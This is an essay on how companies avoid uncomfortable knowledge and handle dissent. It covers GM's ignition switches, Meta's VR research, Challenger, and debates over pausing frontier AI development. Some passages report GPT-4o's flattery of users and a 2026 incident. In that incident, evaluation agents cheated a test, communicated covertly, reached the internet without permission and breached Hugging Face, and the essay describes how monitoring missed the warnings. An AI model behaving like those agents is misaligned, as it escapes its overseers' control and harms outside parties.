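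GM had asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that GM's engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall while moving. They did not treat stalling as a safety problem because those investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail too, so they debated whether any possible repair was worth the money. According to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, staff saw stalling as a matter of "customer convenience".

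In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number, so investigators spent years wondering why newer Cobalts had such a different accident record. People outside GM connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. By 2011 GM's own staff suspected a link, and the company's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem so long. The investigation made little progress until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took some switches apart and found that GM had changed them. The recall began ten months later. NHTSA (2014), the US road safety regulator, said a GM team met on 17 December 2013, did not agree to report the defect, and did not meet again until 31 January.

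Valukas blamed incompetence and neglect and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), published by NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys. GM dismissed 15 employees. Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM, and critics thought his report was too kind to the company. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, said the report was in effect "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. A lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, whose case helped bring about the recall, said GM knew about the danger and chose to ignore it, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

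If Valukas is right, GM did not calculate that it was better off not knowing. A company making that calculation would probably have repaired a faulty switch early on. But GM's employees had learned to write about faults in a way that made danger harder to recognise. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes a notice GM sent to dealers in February 2005, which said that the engine could "stall". CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that the draft of a later service bulletin also used the word, but GM removed it before sending the bulletin to dealers and the regulator that December. It also reports that staff habitually avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention.

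In 2008, GM formally taught staff to avoid dozens of "judgment words", from "dangerous", "defect" and "safety" to "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", according to slides attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014). Staff were to call a problem an "issue, condition, matter" and to say that a defective part "does not perform to design". Some of this advice was reasonable. An engineer learns less from "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" than from a note that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for several minutes. GM also told staff to make sure someone dealt with every risk they identified. But a manager could read an exact description of a stall without learning that it could kill someone, which was what mattered with the Cobalt.

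GM used one slide to teach employees to write down only facts. It shows a 1999 DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at a trial. The regulator wanted a survey on cars that moved from park into reverse, and the manager who wrote the memo listed as a significant risk that the survey might give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The memo is a rare written record of a company treating what it might learn about its product as a risk.

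The 2008 training came too late to explain the decisions of 2004 and 2005, although it may have reinforced existing habits. Some of those habits seem to have come from rumour rather than official instructions. *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a post by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that several employees told Valukas they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, and that Valukas described this belief as an urban myth.

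GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and paid a $35 million fine, the maximum for a related series of violations. It also agreed to disavow parts of the training and never to delay a recall meeting because it had not found a defect's cause or a remedy. OpenAI's economists allegedly worked under the opposite rule, that a problem had to wait until there was a solution. A GM spokesman said the company had changed its safety culture since 2008 and now encouraged staff to be more open about defects, according to The Hill's *GM to staff*.

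Liability may have made GM's staff more guarded, but it also had a good effect in this case, because an expert hired for a lawsuit found the changed switch.

### Meta's virtual reality research

Former Meta researchers describe lawyers intervening much more directly. On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had both studied people using Meta's virtual reality products, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given Congress many internal documents. The group alleged that after Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, Meta's lawyers began screening studies of young people in virtual reality and sometimes altered or blocked them. The group said the aim was to give the company plausible deniability.

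The Washington Post, which reviewed the documents, described a November 2021 presentation on limiting the risks of sensitive research. One suggestion was to involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep the work confidential. Another was to describe findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant", much as GM had taught its engineers.

The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany in 2023. According to Sattizahn, a mother told the researchers that she did not let her sons interact with strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son then said that adults had several times sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said that a superior ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their written records of what the teenager had said.

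Meta denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. The spokesperson also said that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies in its headset division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. Meta added that privacy rules require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

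Meta's approval of 180 studies is good evidence that it did not simply stop asking. But the figure doesn't show how many proposals the lawyers rejected, or what they changed in those they approved. The privacy rule is a reasonable explanation for deleting a young child's data, but the boy who spoke was a teenager, and it is unclear how far the rule applied to him. Outsiders can check the allegation about wording more easily than the one about deleting the interview, because the advice on wording survives in a document, while the evidence for the order to delete is mainly the researchers' own account.

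### GPT-4o

Harm from a chatbot can be even harder to prove, because a user in distress may have had many other problems. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the standard model in ChatGPT. The model was an early test of how an AI company handles that kind of risk.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in a post the following week that its automated evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly "off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have measured what they had noticed, and it released the update based on the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision.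 In November 2025 The New York Times reported that people who tried the new version had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the usage figures looked good. The correction was quick and the explanation candid. But this was a repair, in the terms of the model above, because OpenAI could go back to the previous version of GPT-4o and lose hardly any business.

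The lawsuits that followed concerned GPT-4o as a whole. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide two weeks before the April update, sued OpenAI in California. To show that OpenAI could have known he was in danger, they said in their complaint that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If OpenAI had never scanned conversations for signs of self-harm, the family could not have cited that figure. In November, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

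In October 2025, with the Raine case under way, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI then claimed 800 million weekly users, so each figure comes to more than a million people. A company that simply avoided incriminating knowledge would hardly have made these estimates. But OpenAI published them alongside the news that its latest model handled such conversations much better, so it already had a solution to announce.

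OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days after users protested. Some of them had grown attached to it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then the company had little to lose by withdrawing it, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would have given up GPT-4o on safety grounds while most of its users still depended on it.

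## Whether to pause development: who has to prove what

OpenAI lost little by retiring GPT-4o, because its customers already had a newer model to use. A company that pauses development has much more to lose, because it stops work on the models it hopes to sell next. Anyone inside who argues for a pause faces three obstacles. Rivals gain if one company stops alone. The founders may have started the company believing it should be at the frontier. And staff may have to prove that continuing is dangerous, without managers having to prove that it is safe.

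### Pausing alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if they both cooperated. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two rival companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
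| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing together.

These numbers assume that a company would like to be the only one still building. If its managers thought powerful AI was dangerous even for whoever built it first, the payoff for building alone might be 2 instead of 4. The company would then do best to pause if its rival paused and to continue if its rival continued, which is called a stag hunt. A slowdown in a stag hunt may only require that each company can check that the others have stopped, while in a prisoner's dilemma it needs someone who can punish a company for carrying on.

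Anthropic writes as if it were in a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Under some commitments in its safety framework, it aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. But outsiders cannot see a company's real payoffs, and a company that intended to race ahead would also say it was only waiting for the others.

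The fear of losing ground is realistic. When OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, an analyst who goes by ChrisGPT said Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it kept going while everyone else held back, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That is one commentator's guess, but OpenAI's managers must have considered the possibility too. A company can probably recover from a two-week pause, but it may never catch up if it stops indefinitely.

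### A company that believes it should be at the frontier

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report explains why the company thinks it should build some of the world's most capable models. The company says this lets it develop safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, speak with an authority it would otherwise lack when telling governments what the technology does, and put extra effort into uses such as medical research. Anthropic says it should not preserve its place at the frontier "at all costs", but that losing it would mean losing a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good.

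This is a serious argument, and many of the staff presumably joined because they believed it. An employee who proposes stopping therefore challenges their colleagues' reason for working there, as well as threatening next year's revenue.

It also makes evidence of danger harder to interpret. If a company thinks a careful developer at the frontier makes everyone safer, signs that its technology is becoming more dangerous can be a reason to stay at the frontier as well as a reason to stop. Anthropic says in the February report that its account of these benefits may have to carry more weight if the risks rise. This reasoning could be correct, but a company that uses it needs to decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop.

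Parts of the February report also support the opposite case. Anthropic acknowledges that its progress may speed up other developers, who can train on its models' outputs, work out how it achieved its results, and attract investors once it has shown that the business is profitable. If so, pausing alone would also slow its rivals somewhat. Anthropic says it is not obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster development leaves less time for research and regulation, for example, but may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

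### The night before Challenger launched

Nobody can settle these arguments with a test, so it matters a lot what happens when the evidence is unclear. The best-known example comes from spaceflight.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about whether the space shuttle Challenger could launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the cold. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and cold rubber springs back more slowly to fill a gap. The forecast put the seals at just under 30°F. They recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far, when hot gas had leaked past a seal and left the worst soot they had seen.

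Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately, which lasted about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their case against launching. Then Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's four managers voted among themselves and returned to the call to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

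Boisjoly and Lund both told the presidential commission on the accident that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but that night, Boisjoly said, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". They couldn't, because they did not know the temperature at which a seal would fail, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F.

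The data supported a much stronger case than the engineers made. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, whose launch temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and so seemed to show little effect of temperature. The commission's 1986 report also counted the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. This would not have proved that Challenger was going to explode. The engineers also had only a few hours to prepare, while the commission knew which part had failed.

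The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and found that people at NASA had followed the rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, worked out how much erosion the seal could tolerate and accepted the risk. When a later flight came back with more damage, they repeated the process, this time with a precedent for accepting it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly reinterpret a warning sign as acceptable until they stop seeing it as a warning.

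She also described structural secrecy, the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from understanding what is going on, even when nobody is hiding anything. Each specialist knows part of what is happening, and reports become shorter and more confident as they move up the hierarchy. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had advised against it.

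Vaughan's account complicates the story of the reversed burden of proof. Marshall's managers routinely demanded numbers for any engineering claim, and they saw themselves as treating Thiokol's warning no differently. Thiokol's charts also had real inconsistencies. If she is right, a manager can reverse the burden of proof unintentionally by holding a warning to the same standard of evidence as an ordinary proposal. A warning usually comes early, when there is little data, so it will often fail to meet that standard.

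AI companies often have to make decisions with evidence as unclear as Thiokol's. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were released before the results were ready. With the same ambiguous evidence, development continues if staff have to prove danger but stops if managers have to prove safety.

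Anthropic says it took the precautionary side in such cases and added the safeguards, and that it could do so at reasonable cost. A company can act on an unproven warning much more easily when the precaution is to add a filter than when it is to stop training.

### OpenAI's warnings and pauses

In 2026 OpenAI received several warnings that it was losing control of models in training, but continued the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared internal service, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission, but work continued. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did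 not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the service they had been using. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. Within days the agents were back on the internet and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

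At each point, people seem to have considered a narrower question than whether the company still controlled its models. The on-call staff considered one evaluation, and the security team had to repair a broken service. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the improvised message board or how important the communication between agents was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. This is close to what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy.

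It is less clear whether staff had also come to treat the behaviour as normal. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on a test, and OpenAI points out that AI systems have found such shortcuts for at least a decade. A researcher who had seen hundreds of harmless shortcuts could easily have assumed the new behaviour was harmless too. OpenAI has not given this as the reason, and it is still reviewing how staff handled the signals.

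OpenAI also missed warnings because it did not run its existing monitoring software on these evaluations. The software reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's blog post says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". According to Constantin, the technical report published the same day says "could" instead. "Should" means that staff had enough evidence to act on, while "could" means only that they had an opportunity.

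On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after the incident it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also had another reason for caution, because it had decided on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra models might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks.

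The most interesting change puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it now pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to show that a launch was unsafe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the rules had not been clear enough before.

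The 30-minute rule covers particular alarms about work in progress. Staff cannot use it to ask whether OpenAI should be training such a model at all. It also works only if the monitoring detects the problem and people respond as the rule requires.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months after an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way, on 20 September, to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. The September incident did far less harm than July's, so OpenAI had evidently lowered its threshold for stopping. But Kahn concludes that the improvements made after the first pause were insufficient, and OpenAI had made them under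 strong pressure to get them right.

These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop despite competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to DIGIT. However, OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company and that company had publicly disclosed the intrusion. In Argyris's terms, hiding the error had become more threatening than fixing it. In May and June, when only OpenAI's staff knew of the warnings, the warnings had not stopped the work.

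### Anthropic's case for carrying on

Anthropic's original promise to pause could in principle have forced it to stop development even if no incident had occurred, whatever other developers were doing. The company dropped the promise in February 2026, as Shapero (2026) reported, and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that the ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections the old policy would eventually have required, citing a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards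 loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest, but Anthropic did so before reaching the levels at which the promise might have been hard to keep.

The strength of its main argument, that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers to set the pace, depends on which competitors are close behind. In August 2026 one of Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI, was holding back its own largest training run, so a pause by Anthropic then would not have left OpenAI moving at full speed. But Anthropic could not know how long OpenAI would hold back, and it had other competitors.

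In June, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published a report arguing that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The report said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and warned that AI systems might eventually design their successors with little human involvement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the report as a call for a verifiable way to pause. Verification matters if developers are in a stag hunt, because each would be willing to pause if it could confirm that the others were pausing too.

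Two months later Anthropic again had to say whether its own work was worth the risk. In its August 2026 risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was already making heavy internal use of an unreleased system, "Model 2", that was noticeably better than its best public model at many tasks. It said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities. It had no plans to release Model 2, but Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly.

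In section 5.3 of the August report, Anthropic sets out the benefits of being a frontier company. They include delaying the wider release of a model with strong cyber abilities, refusing some surveillance and weapons work, supporting safety legislation and publishing information about risks. Anthropic concludes that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. It had reached the same conclusion in February, when it judged the risks low and called its effect on the speed of other developers a caveat that was hard to analyse.

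Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's view of the costs and benefits is to be expected, since "they cannot be objective about this". He sees both sides of the question and praises Anthropic for disclosing embarrassing failures in the same document, but he objects to Anthropic being the judge. The people who weigh the costs and benefits work for the company, own shares in it or have built careers on its strategy, and many of the benefits are things Anthropic itself does.

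An argument can be sound even if its author profits from it, and some of the benefits Anthropic claims can be checked. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of its own, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require something similar, which supports its claim to have influenced others. The harms are harder to judge. The February determination gives no estimate of the harm Anthropic might do by speeding up its rivals, and no level of risk at which its conclusion would change. Between February and August, the assessed risk rose and the company's confidence fell, but the conclusion stayed the same. The conclusion may well be right, because a risk can rise and still be worth taking, but readers can't tell how much further the risk would have to rise to change it. Outside evaluators have since reviewed parts of the August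 report, though a better estimate of the risk would not show how much the benefits are worth.

Even so, somebody at Anthropic regularly has to state in writing whether the company should continue development, which happens at few other companies. An employee who thinks it should not can challenge a specific text.

### Which kinds of pause people can now discuss

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, and warned that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief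 executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

At least some employees of AI companies seem able to talk openly about slowing down. The signatories used their own names, and OpenAI responded with a statement of support. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company as believing that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI advances. An employee who says they can argue for slowing down at work without suffering for it may well be right. At Anthropic, they would be agreeing with the chief executive. The atmosphere was different at Meta. The Next Web noted that Mark Zuckerberg attacked the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his own chief scientist signed.

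The signatories did not call for a pause and argued that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This also made the statement easier to sign, because people could do so without suggesting that their own employer should do anything differently that week. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many signatories would support stopping their own company's next training run, or of what would happen to someone who proposed it.

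Amodei has gone further than the statement. In September he called for a slowdown, which Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also let governments block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

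Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company can afford compliance more easily than a newcomer. But a government that could block training could also block Anthropic's, and Anthropic could not overrule it by publishing a new version of its policy. If the law required a company to justify a training run before starting it, the burden of proof would also shift away from staff with doubts. The effect would depend largely on how the law defined a risky run and whether the government had to prove the danger before acting.

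When people disagree about whether AI companies can discuss a pause, they often have different pauses in mind:

- **A pause after an incident** is now ordinary business at OpenAI, which has done it twice. Staff can point to something that went wrong, the pause has a purpose, and managers can say what would end it.
- **A coordinated slowdown** has become a respectable cause, and chief executives argue for it in public. It costs a company little to support one until governments and rivals agree to it, so its popularity is weak evidence of what a company would give up.
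- **A lone halt**, in which one company stops frontier development because of its own assessment while its rivals continue, remains the hardest to win support for. Anthropic discusses it openly but no longer promises it.

Anyone can read Anthropic's reasons against halting alone, so the subject is not undiscussable in Argyris's sense, but getting a different answer is difficult. An employee who favours a halt has to show that the danger outweighs everything the company hopes to achieve at the frontier, using tests that the company says are becoming less able to measure its models. The employee then has to convince executives who have already published the opposite conclusion. Some outsiders have given up on persuading them, and in November several nonprofits asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies.

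## Whether the leadership is wrong: careers, loyalty and boards

An employee who argues for a pause can blame competition, but one who thinks the chief executive is taking the company in the wrong direction has to criticise the most powerful person in it. Only the directors, whom most employees never meet, can act on that criticism.

Employees' criticism of the leadership usually goes through their managers. An employee's manager writes the reviews that determine pay and promotion, and has a manager of their own to please. Everyone involved may also own shares in the company. Staff at a private AI company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a scandal about the leadership threatens their savings. Those who believe in the leaders' plan may sincerely think the critic is mistaken.

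Directors should hardly be reassured by a year without serious criticism of their chief executive, because criticism can be lost at each step on its way to them. In an invented example, a criticism has to pass through four people to reach the board, and each passes it on 70% of the time. The board hears it 24% of the time. If the last of the four is the chief executive it concerns, who passes it on only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. Suppose the directors begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that their chief executive is making a serious mistake, and that somebody below would notice it. If they hear nothing, they should lower their estimate to 16% in the first case and only to 19% in the second.

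### Rewarding agreement with the manager

Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that ordinary performance pay can produce this kind of filtering. In *Why Yes Men*, a plain-language version on Overcoming Bias, a manager wants to estimate something, such as the chance that a product harms its users. An employee can work to find out, and the manager has a rougher estimate of their own. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the manager can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the manager's own estimate.

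This does no damage as long as the employee has no idea what the manager thinks, because an honest estimate of the truth is then also the best guess at the manager's view. But suppose the employee's evidence points to 30% and the manager has let slip that the figure is probably about 10%. To the manager, a report of 30% will look like worse work than a report of 15%. An employee who knows exactly what the manager thinks has no reason to do the research.

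The result depends on the employee being judged only against the manager's opinion and being able to learn something about that opinion. A company then has to trade effort against honesty, because larger rewards encourage both hard work and flattery. Prendergast concluded that some firms would do better to give up incentive pay, and that firms with this problem would tend to centralise decisions.

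Judgements about an AI company's strategy meet both conditions unusually well. They are harder to check than an engineer's claim that a program works, because it may take many years to learn whether a company was right to stay at the frontier. Chief executives also publish their opinions on that question.

*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that the problem is avoidable in theory, because a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, but few employees have such a contract. Removing individual bonuses may not be enough, because competition for promotion can also create yes men, according to *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013). Overcoming Bias objects that managers in Prendergast's model should hide their opinions until the reports are in, whereas real managers with yes men tend to announce theirs,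 perhaps because they would look incompetent to their own bosses if all their staff disagreed with them.

### When denial spreads

Prendergast's employees knowingly shade the truth, but people can also talk themselves out of believing it, as Bénabou (2013) describes in *Groupthink*. In his model, members of a group all see the same bad news about a shared project, and each can either accept it and stop or explain it away and carry on. People enjoy expecting a good future and dread a bad one, so denial feels better now but leads to worse decisions.

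How tempting denial is depends on what colleagues do. Suppose that carrying on after bad news does real damage. If colleagues accept the news, they stop and prevent most of the damage, so the news is bearable. If they are in denial, anyone who accepts the news must also accept that the others are about to make things much worse, which makes denial more attractive to each person. The effect reverses when colleagues' optimism helps everyone, as in a team that keeps trying when it is behind, because their effort makes the bad news less bad and easier to face.

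Let q be the chance of good news, H the value of carrying on if the news is good, L its value if the news is bad (a negative number), and d the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − q)(H − L) < d(−L)

and if its members' appetite for hope falls within a certain range. With q = 0.8, H = 10 and L = −5, the left side is 3 and the right side is 5d, so more than 60% of a person's payoff must depend on colleagues. Bénabou concludes that the danger is greatest in close-knit groups whose members share a common fate and have few ways out.

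Denial also tends to spread from leaders to employees more than the other way round, because a chief executive's mistakes can put employees out of work, while one employee's mistakes hardly affect the chief executive.

Bénabou reports some evidence that people in failing businesses really believed in them. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved their money out, though they could have at almost any time. Before the 2008 crash, mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have done that if they had privately expected a crash. But he says nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm, and many of his cases come from famous disasters.

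His conditions only partly fit AI companies. Researchers there can usually find another job quickly, which should weaken shared denial, but unsold shares and a sense of taking part in something historic should strengthen it.

Whether an anonymous hotline helps depends on which theory is right. It helps an employee who knows about a mistake and fears the manager, but one who has explained the bad news away has nothing to report. Bénabou still favours protecting dissenters, as long as the organisation sets up the protection in advance. People gain less by denying bad news if they expect it to resurface. Once a group is deep in denial, its members may all want to silence whoever brings the news.

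### What employees keep to themselves

Interviews suggest that silence towards superiors is common. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, all part-time MBA students at one university. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common issue was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned, while eight mentioned ethics or fairness.

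Twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging relationships they relied on, ten thought speaking up would be futile and nine feared punishment, such as losing a promotion. These differences are too small to mean much in a sample this size. A rule against retaliation addresses only the fear of punishment. One woman in finance said that it is very hard to get work done once people think of you as difficult, and that many people with such labels leave.

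Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. A board can therefore be unaware of a problem that many employees discuss among themselves.

The interviewees volunteered in exchange for a chance to win a restaurant voucher, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to take part. Even people who usually speak up could have kept quiet "at least once". But Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey that supports the same conclusion. Industry Week surveyed 845 line managers, and only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

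Morrison and Milliken blame much of employees' silence on senior managers who fear negative feedback and find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from below. They also think employees can exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone disagrees with a decision and later misses a promotion, colleagues may link the two events even if they were unrelated, and the story spreads. Staff can therefore be afraid of a chief executive who has never punished a critic. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a later experiment and two surveys in which Morrison and two colleagues found that feeling powerless played a key role in keeping people quiet.

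### Paul Moore and HBOS

As head of regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank formed when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001, Paul Moore had an official duty to speak up. Moore says he warned the board in July 2004 that the bank was going too fast and that its sales drive was out of balance with its controls. He also says the finance director, Mike Ellis, kept the warning out of the minutes (Fraser, *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby's claims*). The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him that November. Moore quotes a memo in which Crosby wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone".

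Crosby gave Parliament a different account in 2012. He said that Ellis was retiring and the bank wanted to give risk a higher profile, so it created a risk director's post on the executive board. In his account, the bank chose Jo Dawson, partly for her experience on the business side, and that left no sensible role for Moore.

After Moore complained, the bank's chairman, Lord Stevenson, hired KPMG, the bank's own auditor, to investigate. domain-b's *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (2009) puts KPMG's fees from HBOS at £11.4 million in one year and £11.2 million the year before. KPMG cleared the bank in 2005. It found that Moore had not lost his job for being "excessively robust" in his duties, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Accountancy Age's *KPMG faces FRC investigation over HBOS work* (2012) reports that KPMG blamed personality clashes.

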